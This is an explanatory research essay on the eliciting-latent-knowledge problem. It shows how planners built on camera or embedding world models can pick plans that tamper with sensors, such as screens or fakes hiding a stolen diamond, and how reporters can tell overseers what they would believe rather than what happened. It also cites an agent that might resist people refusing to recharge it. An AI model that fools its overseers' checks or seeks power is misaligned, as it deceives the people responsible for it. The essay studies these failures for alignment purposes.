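# Eliciting latent knowledge from a world model that does not use language

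## What was the original problem, and why was it about a camera and not a chatbot?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. It concerns models that, in learning to predict some part of the world, come to represent facts that never appear in their output. The task is to get such a model to report those facts truthfully. These facts are "latent" in the statistical sense that the model uses them in its computation but nobody observes them directly.

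The standard formulation comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem and explained why each of a series of possible solutions might fail. Their running example is a security system built around a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop given a sequence of actions. This one predicts what a camera will show. It has no language of its own, and neither do joint-embedding models, which are world models that predict internal codes instead of pictures.

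### A vault and its camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It contains many sensors and actuators, which in the right combination can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system controls them in three steps.

1. A learned model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. It outputs the footage it expects the camera to record if the vault carries out those actions.
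2. People watch such forecasts and rate them. A further model learns to predict the ratings, so that not every forecast needs a human viewer.
3. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast gets the best rating. The vault then executes it.

Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search. A real system would use a smarter search and replan between actions, but they do not think this changes the argument.

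A person can rate a plan in this setup without understanding it. Most of the useful plans may be far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still look at the predicted footage and see a diamond on a pedestal. The problem is that the person rates only the footage, and the same footage can have several causes. The diamond may be safe, or the plan may have swapped it for a convincing fake or interfered with the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander's popular account, gives the simple example of a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. If the predicted footage looks the same, the plans get the same rating, so the search does not favor the one in which the diamond survives. Where fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief, the search will tend to find a plan that fools the camera.

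Christiano had sketched almost the same system earlier in the year in *My research methodology* (2021), where he also pointed out that a staged scene can look better than any future the system could actually bring about. The system would then select tampering even when an honest plan would have worked.

The AI doesn't have to be malicious or stupid for this to happen. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Alexander warns against reading the taped photograph as a case of the thief outwitting the AI. The AI could be far more capable than the thief and the outcome would be the same, because it was selected only for getting good ratings.

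An owner will first think of installing more sensors, such as cameras that watch the other cameras or a guard who walks in and looks. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but refuse to rely on it. They count the guard as one more sensor, since a capable enough system could incapacitate the guard and forge the guard's report. They also don't want owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own vault. They want a way to ask the predictor whether the footage shows what is really happening in the room. If the answer is "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

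*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that a predictor must have some internal trace of camera tampering to forecast the footage accurately. Suppose a plan slides a screen in front of the lens shortly before a thief arrives. A model that tracked only the room would forecast a thief in the picture, so an accurate model must somehow take account of the screen. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The paper keeps the quotation marks and offers informal criteria for knowledge instead of a definition.

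The reporter is the component meant to bring this knowledge out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the predictor as working in two stages, first figuring out what is going on and then rendering it as video. The reporter is a second "head", an output branch that shares the predictor's first stage but answers questions instead of producing video.

An appendix gives a concrete example using a variational autoencoder, a standard type of generative model (a model that learns to produce data like the data it has seen). The model represents its estimate of the situation as a vector of numbers called the latent state, *z*. One function gives a probability distribution over *z* from the earlier footage and the actions, p(*z* | before, action). A second also uses the later footage, p(*z* | before, action, after). A third generates the later footage from *z*, p(after | *z*). Training raises the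 probability of the footage that really followed and penalises the difference between the first two distributions. The reporter takes *z* and a question and returns an answer. Since the model also generates its footage from *z*, a reporter that reads *z* has access both to whatever the model has inferred about the room and to the picture that a person will see.

### Two reporters with the same score

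ARC's starting point for training a reporter is to use cases that people can judge. A weak AI runs the vault, so anyone who watches the footage can tell what happened and any tampering is blatant. People answer questions about these cases, and the reporter is trained on their answers in the hope that it will still answer correctly when a stronger planner does things no person can follow. Christiano and colleagues find this hope reasonable on its face, because the predictor already has a model of the situation and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that model.

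To see how the hope could fail they need some definite account of what goes on inside the predictor. They assume that it reasons with a Bayes net (short for Bayesian network), which is a diagram of a probability distribution. Each node stands for a variable: whether the diamond is in the room, the voltage on some wire, the picture on the camera. An arrow between two nodes means that the probabilities at its head depend on the value at its tail. Every node carries a rule that gives its probabilities for each setting of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Multiplied together, the rules give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

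P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Running a Bayes net forwards is easy. You draw values for the top nodes, then for the nodes below them, and so on. Inference, which means reasoning from evidence back to its causes, can take a huge amount of computation because it requires working out which hidden states best explain the observation.

In the test case, the predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, infers a joint distribution over everything else, and uses it to predict the later footage. If it predicts a safe-looking diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, that distribution must include the tampering. The person who labels the training data reasons with a different Bayes net, whose nodes are human concepts. That person sees all the footage and the actions, infers what happened, and answers using the nodes the question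 concerns.

A reporter can fill in the human nodes in two ways. The direct translator, the one ARC wants, computes each of them from the predictor's nodes. For example, a person might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator then only has to find the point where the diamond is and check which of the human options covers it. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human inference procedure on them, and outputs what a person would believe after watching.

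The authors admit that they cannot say in general what the translating functions should be, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so that a translation could go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human net. To show that the contrast can nevertheless be exact they work through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Observers in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They know nothing of cells and think in terms of objects, one of which has size five and drifts diagonally. The predictor holds a probability distribution P_M over complete histories τ of the grid. Asked how likely it is that a given object is at a given place and time, the two reporters compute:

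Direct translator: Σ_τ P_M(τ) × [1 if τ has the object's cell pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0]

Human simulator: Σ_τ P_M(τ) × P_H(object at that place and time | cell counts in τ)

Here P_H is the probability that a human observer would assign. The lower formula depends on the history τ only through its cell counts, so the human simulator treats two histories with equal counts the same way, whatever the cells are doing. Sensor tampering makes different histories look the same.

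Back in the vault, the two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| What happens | What a person concludes from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind an obviously fake picture | No | No | No |
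| The plan swaps it for a fake that no viewer could detect | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, where people cannot supply a reliable label. On all the other rows both match the labels perfectly, so they have the same training loss, the number that measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, therefore gets no signal from the data about which reporter to produce. If it produces the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, because a plan that fools the viewer will also lead the reporter to give a reassuring answer.

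When a person labels a case wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see several promising ways to reduce the error rate, and because the simulator and the translator would fit the labels equally well even if the labels were perfect.

When ARC announced the work, it said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That difficulty predates ARC's vault example. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to a goal defined in one model of the world when an agent replaces that model. For example, a goal about the motion of atoms would have to be translated from classical to quantum physics. John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human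 values depend on latent variables in people's own world models, and asked what, if anything, corresponds to those variables in the world or in another agent's model.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC's way of working resembles a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, such as one where the predictor and the person have different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce there, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may object that the situation is implausible or contradicts itself, and may demand more detail. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

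A single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, and many kinds of failure count as plausible. Christiano and colleagues test proposals against a predictor that is a tidy Bayes net, though nobody expects a trained neural network to be one. They argue that a network might be one, at least in parts, and that a strategy meant to work however the predictor turns out has to work in that case too. They add that it would be odd for a method to succeed on messy predictors and fail on a clean one, where the right answer is easy to describe. Some stories are still too implausible to count. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a model that simulates the world at the level of atoms, then rules it out because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. He keeps only a weaker version, in which the model is coarser but still alien to human ways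 of thinking.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives two reasons for requiring a solution that works in the worst case. A method that relies on people being able to check an AI's work may hold until systems reach roughly human ability and then fail, with little warning and little time to find another. Research on the worst case should also go faster, because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and simple extreme examples count as valid tests.

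The model with its reporter must also run about as fast as the original, predict about as well when nobody is asking it questions, and take a similar amount of computation to train. Without this requirement, a builder could replace the powerful predictor with a weaker one that people understand. ARC worries that somebody else would then build the powerful one.

A counterexample in this game shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but it is very weak evidence of how often the strategy would fail on the networks that people actually train. Despite the counterexamples, Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution is possible. Each counterexample also depends on assumptions about the predictor, so anyone applying it to a different kind of model has to check whether those assumptions still hold.

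The last rule of the game limits the questions. A breaker wins only if the answer is unambiguously wrong, on a matter that people understand. Swapping the diamond for a fake and stealing the original counts, but replacing its atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years does not, since people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this the narrow version of the problem. The model does not have to explain concepts that people lack. A robber may still use technology beyond anyone's comprehension, as long as the diamond is plainly gone.

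The useful question is often why things look the way they do. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. A predictor that represents only fluctuating physical fields may contain nothing that stays constant and corresponds to "the chair". Christiano and colleagues argue that the reporter should still say it is the same chair, because it looks the same as a result of having stayed there. If someone had swapped it for a carefully chosen double, the reporter would be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened. Similarly, the vault's owner wants to know whether the picture shows a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone faked the picture.

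A drawback of this narrowness is that the reporter may leave out causes people don't already understand. Suppose tiny machines in a man's brain tip him towards "seven" when a friend asks him for a random number. ARC would let the reporter call his choice chance, because people had no better explanation of it to begin with. ARC thinks narrow answers may still be enough for safety, because if AI systems can keep people safe and able to learn, people can settle the harder questions later. Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's announcement, objected that even "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, and that a system under pressure to find the places where that model fails will find them. This seems right as a warning about deployment, but it is a weaker objection to the research method, which needs only some cases on which everybody agrees, such as the swapped diamond.

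### Why footage and not conversation

Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* presents the same problem through a chatbot, which helps show why the original used a camera. Someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror. A crude model answers that the mirror is broken. A more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because texts that begin this way tend to continue that way. The second answer is false as a statement about mirrors but good as a prediction of text, which is all the model had learned to make. It is hard to say whether the model ever made a statement about mirrors, because its predictions and its apparent testimony use the same words.

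In the vault example, if the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond and the camera records one, the forecast is correct even if the diamond is no longer in the vault. A viewer who concludes that the diamond is still there has a false belief. We can therefore describe separately what is in the room, what the model outputs and what a person concludes. The two reporters differ only in which of these they track.

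Christiano and colleagues explain in a note that they chose a generative model because it is the cleanest and simplest case. They say the problem statement applies almost verbatim to any system trained by gradient descent that has picked up some knowledge that helps it lower its loss, and they mention agents trained by reward without any explicit world model. They also discuss language models, whose inner workings they describe as already partly unrecognisable. They leave open whether these models mostly work with human concepts that nobody has located yet, or will become harder to understand as they reach and pass human abilities. In the second case, it will become less and less clear whether the models' words express what they represent or merely predict what a person would say. This is the same distinction as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, but it is much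 harder to see in a language model.

The vault example still involves language. The formal problem asks for a modified model that can answer a question in natural language after producing its usual outputs. The reporter, which gives the answer, is the only part of the design that uses words. But ARC's rules for a fair counterexample also require the breaker to argue that the model understood the question, and it is enough to show that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question. Christiano had already written in *My research methodology* that it was reasonable to set aside models that cannot speak natural language. So the predictor in ARC's hard cases outputs only video but is also an expert on human language. A model trained only on video may not be, and a wrong answer from its reporter might show only that nothing in the system had ever connected the question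 to the world.

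## What changes when the model predicts embeddings instead of video?

ARC's predictor produces video that a person can watch, but a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) does not. A JEPA turns each camera image into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and learns to predict the embedding of the next image. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) explains the appeal using a field of grass. A model that draws the next frame must place every blade, even though nobody can predict where each one will be, while a model that predicts embeddings can ignore the grass and follow a moving object.

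If the model predicts embeddings, the vault's owner no longer has the predicted video that people were supposed to rate, so the planner needs another way to choose between plans. Current systems usually use the distance between two embeddings.

### Encoder, predictor and collapse

LeWorldModel is small enough to describe completely. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built it from two networks. The encoder takes a camera frame *o* and returns an embedding *z* of 192 numbers. The predictor, which in a JEPA means the network that forecasts embeddings, takes the current embedding and an action *a* and returns a forecast *ẑ* of the next one:

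z_t = enc(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

The model is trained on recordings of frames and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings of the next frame, ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖². The encoder has about 5 million parameters and the predictor about 10 million, and the model trains on a single GPU in a few hours.

The encoder produces both the input and the target, so training can minimize this loss by giving every image the same embedding. The forecast is then always right, but the embedding contains no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse. It can't minimize a video predictor's loss, because the target there is the video the camera recorded.

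LeWorldModel closes the loophole with a second loss term called SIGReg. It takes a batch of embeddings and projects them onto 1,024 random directions, which gives one list of numbers per direction. A statistical test then measures how far each list is from a standard bell curve, and the loss grows with the average mismatch. If the projections onto all possible directions follow the bell curve, the embeddings as a whole have the corresponding many-dimensional distribution. A constant embedding projects to a single point in every direction and so gets a large penalty. The full loss is:

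‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here Z is the batch of embeddings and λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of the second term.

Other models avoid collapse differently. V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and blocks the loss from adjusting the second encoder directly. Maes and colleagues point out that theorists still understand this method poorly. DINO-WM uses a frozen, pretrained image encoder, so it can represent only what that encoder preserves. PLDM trains everything together, as LeWorldModel does, but its loss has seven terms to balance.

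In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show how collapse affects a planner by training LeWorldModel without SIGReg and comparing the costs it gave to random plans. In the normal model, the highest cost was 3 to 30 times the lowest. Without SIGReg, it was about 1.005 times the lowest, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing between plans. The success rate on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, fell from 49.3% to 2.0%.

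### Planning toward a picture

To give LeWorldModel a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns this goal image into an embedding z_g. The planner then looks for actions whose forecast ends close to it, at the lowest cost

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the forecast for the last step. The search method draws 300 random action sequences and runs the predictor forward along each, feeding its forecasts back in as inputs. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them. After at most 30 rounds the agent carries out the plan, looks at the new frame and plans again. A plan covers 25 actions and takes less than a second to find, up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM.

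Wang and colleagues list these success rates, in percent, for LeWorldModel and two other joint-embedding models:

| Model | PushT | Reacher (two-joint arm) | Cube (robot arm moves a cube) | TwoRoom (walk through a door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96 | 86 | 74 | 87 |
| DINO-WM | 74 | 79 | 86 | 100 |
| PLDM | 78 | 78 | 65 | 97 |

LeWorldModel trails both of the others on TwoRoom, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because SIGReg forces the embeddings of a very simple world to fill 192 dimensions. LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM even though a probe, a small model trained to read one quantity from a frozen latent state, recovered the agent's position equally accurately from both models' embeddings.

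V-JEPA 2 applies the idea at a much larger scale. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the model predict their embeddings. They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the embedding of the next frame from earlier frames, actions and arm positions. Its planner also measures distance to the embedding of a goal image, but sums absolute differences instead of squared ones.

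The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It reached target positions in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in just 25% of trials. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three goal images, one for each stage, so they did part of the planning. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while Cosmos, a model that generates video, took about four minutes. This difference helps explain why a developer might choose to predict embeddings instead of video.

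Predicting embeddings is faster, and it may also make planning more successful. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) attached the same predictor and planner to four frozen video encoders in a simulated manipulation task. The planner succeeded in nearly every episode with the two V-JEPA encoders, but failed in most episodes with an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels and with one trained partly by matching videos to text. The encoders also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the training method, but it is still a reason to expect future planners to use embeddings.

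### ARC's model loses a function

LeWorldModel has counterparts for two of the three functions in ARC's autoencoder.

| | ARC's autoencoder | Joint-embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p(z ∣ before, action) | ẑ = pred(enc(before), action) |
| Posterior | p(z ∣ before, action, after) | z = enc(after) |
| Observation | p(after ∣ z) | none |
| Loss | gap between prediction and posterior, minus log p(after ∣ z) | ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z) |

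The prediction term in ARC's loss measures the gap between two probability distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both are bell curves with the same fixed width σ in every direction, this divergence equals the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ², which is LeWorldModel's prediction loss up to a constant factor.

ARC's model would also collapse if it had only this term, because both functions could ignore their inputs and return the same distribution every time. The observation function prevents this because *z* has to contain enough to reproduce the later footage. SIGReg also prevents it, but requires only that embeddings be spread out in a certain way, not that the differences between them represent anything in particular. Which facts about a room the embedding keeps therefore depends on what helps the forecast, and only experiments on trained models can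 show which ones those are.

The posterior changes too. ARC's posterior takes in what came before as well as the final picture, so *z* can include an inference about how that picture came about. LeWorldModel's encoder receives a single frame, so two different histories that end in the same picture end in the same embedding. Christiano and colleagues train their reporter on samples of *z* from the posterior. A reporter trained the same way on enc(after) could learn only what the last picture shows.

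ARC's formal model fits world models that reconstruct images, such as the Dreamer series by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, more closely than it fits models that predict embeddings. Dreamer infers a latent state from its observations and learns in part by reconstructing the camera image from that state. ARC's arguments apply to such a model with few changes.

Someone could train a separate decoder to turn a joint-embedding model's embeddings into pictures. Maes and colleagues did this for LeWorldModel, purely to see what its embeddings contained. When they decoded the model's predictions for the Cube task, the pictures showed the layout of the scene correctly but lost details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. An owner who rated pictures like these would face the same problem as in ARC's original setup, with less detail to judge from.

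Without a decoder, a person exercises judgment only once, when choosing the goal image. In ARC's vault, a fake must convince a viewer, or at least get a high rating from a model trained to predict viewers' ratings. Here it only has to produce an embedding close to the goal's. A photograph taped crookedly over the lens would not fool anyone who looked, but it might score well if the encoder ignores the tape. A plan that reaches the goal without tampering might score badly because the light in the room has changed.

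### A toy vault

Two yes-or-no variables are enough to reproduce the problem: whether the diamond is present and whether a screen is in front of the camera. The screen shows a perfect picture of the diamond on its pedestal.

| Diamond | Screen | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Diamond |
| Present | In place | Diamond |
| Gone | Absent | Empty pedestal |
| Gone | In place | Diamond |

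The planner has two plans to compare. Guarding leaves the camera alone and keeps the diamond with probability 0.90. Stealing always removes the diamond, and gets the screen into place with probability 0.99. The goal image shows the diamond, so let a visible diamond cost 0 and an empty pedestal cost 1. The expected costs are:

Guarding: 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

Stealing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

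The planner picks the theft. A cost that counted missing diamonds would have been 0.10 for guarding and 1 for stealing.

This calculation averages the cost over possible outcomes, but LeWorldModel's predictor returns only one vector per plan. When the outcome is uncertain, the single forecast with the lowest squared error is the average of the possible embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of the diamond picture and the empty pedestal are one unit apart. The forecast for guarding is then 0.10 from the goal and the forecast for stealing is 0.01 from it. The squared costs are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the planner still chooses stealing. V-JEPA 2-AC learns from absolute differences, so its best single forecast is the median of each number in the embedding. The diamond picture is the more likely one under both plans, so both forecasts equal the goal and both plans have zero cost, which gives the planner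 no reason to prefer guarding.

A state that carries some history might distinguish the plans even though their final pictures are identical, but only if the model's earlier inputs differed, either in the frames (the screen sliding into view) or in the actions. LeWorldModel's predictor uses three frames of history in PushT and Cube and only one in TwoRoom, so frames showing the screen moving would soon drop out of its input. V-JEPA 2-AC can use every earlier frame, action and arm position in its context, but it was trained on four-second clips.

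Training must also reward the model for retaining the difference. While the screen stays up, both plans lead to the same next frame, so a predictor that discards information about the screen is just as accurate. If the training recordings include screens that come down again, discarding that information makes predictions worse, because what the camera shows next depends on whether the diamond is still there. A predictor trained on such recordings could learn to represent the missing diamond in its internal activations while forecasting the same embedding for both plans. A reporter would then have to read those activations instead of the forecast. The planner would still choose the theft, since it compares only the forecast with the goal.

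### Costs built into the agent

Yann LeCun, who introduced the JEPA framework, intended agents to be guided by more than a goal image. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) gives the agent an "intrinsic cost" module, a function that takes the current or predicted state of the world and returns a single number for the agent's discomfort. Extreme heat or the use of dangerous tools would raise the number, and joy in nearby people would lower it. A separate critic learns to predict future costs, but the intrinsic cost module must never learn or accept changes from outside, so that the agent's behavior cannot drift. LeCun has since called such built-in limits guardrails, and argues that they would make these agents controllable.

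In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) objects that nobody knows what to put in the module. Some of LeCun's suggestions, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, seem to him to make an agent harder to control. An agent that minds running out of battery power has a reason to prevent people from refusing to recharge it. He thinks removing these drives wouldn't help much, because almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to seek power and resources.

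The drives meant to make the agent kind have a different problem. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. He imagines people scoring video frames for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict these scores, and the designers then freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The agent searches for plans that the network rates highly. Some of these plans will involve scenes unlike any that people scored, and the search favors the ones the network overrates. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent makes films with odd textures that the network classifies as extremely happy people.

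This setup resembles ARC's vault example, where the planner also optimizes against a learned model of people's ratings. Freezing the cost function stops the agent from rewriting it, but the frozen function can still score plans wrongly.

Suppose the guardrail in the toy vault is a detector that assigns a cost of 1 whenever it finds a screen. If it finds a fraction *q* of screens and never raises a false alarm, the expected cost of stealing becomes 0.01 + 0.99*q*, which exceeds guarding's 0.10 when *q* is more than 1/11. Even a quite poor detector would be good enough if these were the only two plans. But a real search tries thousands, and it will choose theft again if one of them uses a kind of screen that the detector almost always misses.

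A detector that reads only the embedding of the final frame does worse still. A perfect screen and a real diamond give it the same input, so it raises the alarm equally often for both. Guarding has a cost of 0.10 + 0.90*q* and stealing has a cost of 0.01 + 0.99*q*, so stealing has the lower cost for every *q* below 1. The guardrail can work only if the state it reads contains the fact that matters and it can find that fact there, which is what ARC wanted a reporter to do. Byrnes calls designing a safe intrinsic cost an open technical problem, without claiming it is impossible, and LeCun's paper does not specify a cost that would solve it.

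### Misranked plans without tampering

Distance between embeddings can mislead a planner even when nobody has tampered with the camera. Wang and colleagues distinguish two properties. A latent state has enough information if probes can read the relevant quantities from it. A planning cost is aligned with the task if it ranks plans in the same order as their real results. Embeddings can contain the information even when a bad outcome lies closer to the goal than a good one.

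They measured the second property on PushT by drawing 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal. They ranked the plans by the model's cost and by how far from the goal each plan ended in the simulator, then measured the agreement between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for the ordinary model and for versions with extra training tasks. One version added a small network trained to recover the action from two successive embeddings. Another also added a second network trained to predict the demonstrator's action from the current and goal embeddings. They discarded both networks before planning.

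| Training | Agreement of rankings | Success on PushT |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With action recovery | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With both extra tasks | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Probe scores for state and actions differed by at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so anyone who judged these models by their probe scores would have considered them equally good. Better ranking of plans cannot explain all of the improvement in success, because the last two versions ranked random plans about equally well but differed greatly in success. The models in the table had made only one pass through the training data. After longer training, the gap in success narrowed to 96% against 98.7%.

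The agreement also fell as the search went on. In a further test on PushT, it was 0.40 for the ordinary model's first random plans, 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final candidates. The extra training did not prevent this. The cost could separate terrible plans from decent ones, but it was almost no help in picking the best of the top plans.

A poor forecast could produce the same symptoms, so it helps to test the model's predictions separately from the distance measure. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) used a model called Fork-JEPA to rank 64 plans from each of about 200 starting points in three tasks. For one-step plans on PushT, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking by the embeddings that the plans actually led to, but only 0.24 with physical distance to the goal. The model had mostly predicted the right embeddings, but distance between embeddings was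 a poor guide to physical distance. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with exact dynamics, and planning toward distant goals still failed.

Scenes where only a small object moves, such as a diamond in an otherwise motionless room, are particularly difficult. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found no correlation between plain LeWorldModel's costs and real costs in such scenes (−0.02), even where the plans had clearly different results. Adding an action-recovery loss raised the correlation to 0.84.

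*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the trouble to measuring straight-line distance between embeddings, when a planner needs an estimate of how many steps away the goal is. Straight-line distance is a fair estimate in open space, but two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close together and many steps apart. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) therefore proposes measuring distance through a network of neighboring embeddings. Another remedy is to learn a cost function that estimates whether the agent can get from one embedding to another. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that such a function correctly ranked plans that plain distance had misranked, though on PushT the ranking improved more clearly than the success rate.

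None of these repairs would protect the diamond. Wang and colleagues prove that the cost ranks plans correctly under certain conditions, one of which is that states with differences that matter must have different embeddings. Formally, for some number μ greater than zero, the distance between two embeddings must always be at least μ times the distance between the real states. In the toy vault, a safe diamond and a missing diamond behind a screen are different states with the same embedding, so μ can only be zero. A learned cost that takes the same two embeddings as input also fails, because it must treat the picture on the screen as the goal.

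## Does the model know what happened off camera?

In arguing for building a reporter, ARC infers what a predictor knows from how accurately it predicts. Christiano and colleagues reason that a predictor could not correctly forecast footage from a tampered camera without representing the tampering. This is a good argument that the predictor represents the tampering, but a weaker one that it represents the theft behind the tampering. Both arguments are weaker still when the model predicts embeddings.

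### What an accurate forecast requires

Suppose that nothing can take down the screen in the toy vault once it is up. The footage will then be the same whether the screen hides a diamond or an empty pedestal, whatever happens next in the vault. A predictor can treat these two cases as one, so it needs only three states: "diamond in view", "empty pedestal in view" and "screen up". It has to distinguish "diamond in view" from "screen up", although they look identical, because a thief's visit changes the picture only when the diamond is in view. So ARC's inference holds for the screen. But the predictor forecasts every frame perfectly even though, once the screen is up, its state doesn't depend on whether the diamond is still there.

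Christiano and colleagues make the stronger claim for one case, in which the predictor forecasts a diamond because the plan will swap the real one for a convincing fake. They think the predictor very likely understands that the real diamond has left the room. This is often reasonable, because a model will usually have to track the steps of a complicated robbery to work out what the camera will show at the end, and a real theft also disturbs things other than the pedestal.

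Another of ARC's examples suggests the opposite. A robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and later steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the footage will be the same whether or not the theft happens. ARC uses this example to show that a reporter trained to answer quickly might stop computing at that point and call the diamond safe. But ARC also notes that a predictor needs no further computation once it has its video, so the predictor might stop there too and never work out whether the theft takes place.

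The owner may not need to know what happened off camera to choose between plans. A truthful answer to "Is the camera showing the room?" is enough to reject every plan that uses a screen. The owner would also reject some harmless plans, in which the screen goes up in front of a diamond that stays put, but losing those plans matters little.

If screens sometimes come down, keeping track of the diamond does improve the forecast. Suppose that half the screens in the training recordings hide an empty pedestal, and that each screen comes down before the next frame with probability *r*. As before, the embeddings of the diamond picture and the empty pedestal are one unit apart. When the screen is up, the lowest expected squared errors for the next frame are:

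Tracking only the screen: (*r*/2) × (1 − *r*/2)

Tracking the diamond as well: ½ × *r*(1 − *r*)

Difference: *r*²/4

Tracking the diamond reduces squared error by 0.25 if every screen comes down immediately, by 0.0025 if one in ten does, and by 0.000025 if one in a hundred does. ARC's autoencoder instead uses a loss based on the log-probability that the model gave to the real footage. Tracking the diamond reduces that loss by about *r*/2 bits when *r*, the fraction of screens that come down, is small. This reduction shrinks tenfold, rather than a hundredfold, when screens come down a tenth as often. Representing a theft that is rarely revealed therefore does particularly little to reduce the loss of a model trained on squared error.

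### Lowering the loss by leaving things out

These figures assume that the embedding records what is on the pedestal, and nothing in the training of a joint-embedding model guarantees this. Write E for the encoder, P for the predictor, *o* and *o′* for successive frames and *a* for the action. The loss is

‖P(E(*o*), *a*) − E(*o′*)‖² + λ · R(E)

where R is a term that prevents collapse, such as SIGReg. For any given encoder, the best predictor returns the average of the embeddings that follow E(*o*) and *a*. What remains of the first term is the scatter around that average. Training can reduce the scatter by improving the predictor, but it can also change the encoder so that there is less to predict.

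Suppose the embedding is a single number, whose variance SIGReg keeps at 1. It could record the brightness of the vault's lamp, which differs between recordings but stays constant within each, or a faint flicker at the edge of the picture, which changes at random from frame to frame. If both quantities follow a bell curve, SIGReg's penalty is the same for any mixture of them. If the flicker makes up a share *w* of the embedding's variance, successive embeddings have a correlation of 1 − *w*, and the lowest possible prediction error is 1 − (1 − *w*)². The loss is therefore lowest when *w* is zero, so training favors discarding the flicker even if it is the only visible sign of a screen. A real embedding holds many numbers, so an encoder may keep the flicker anyway, but the loss doesn't require it to.

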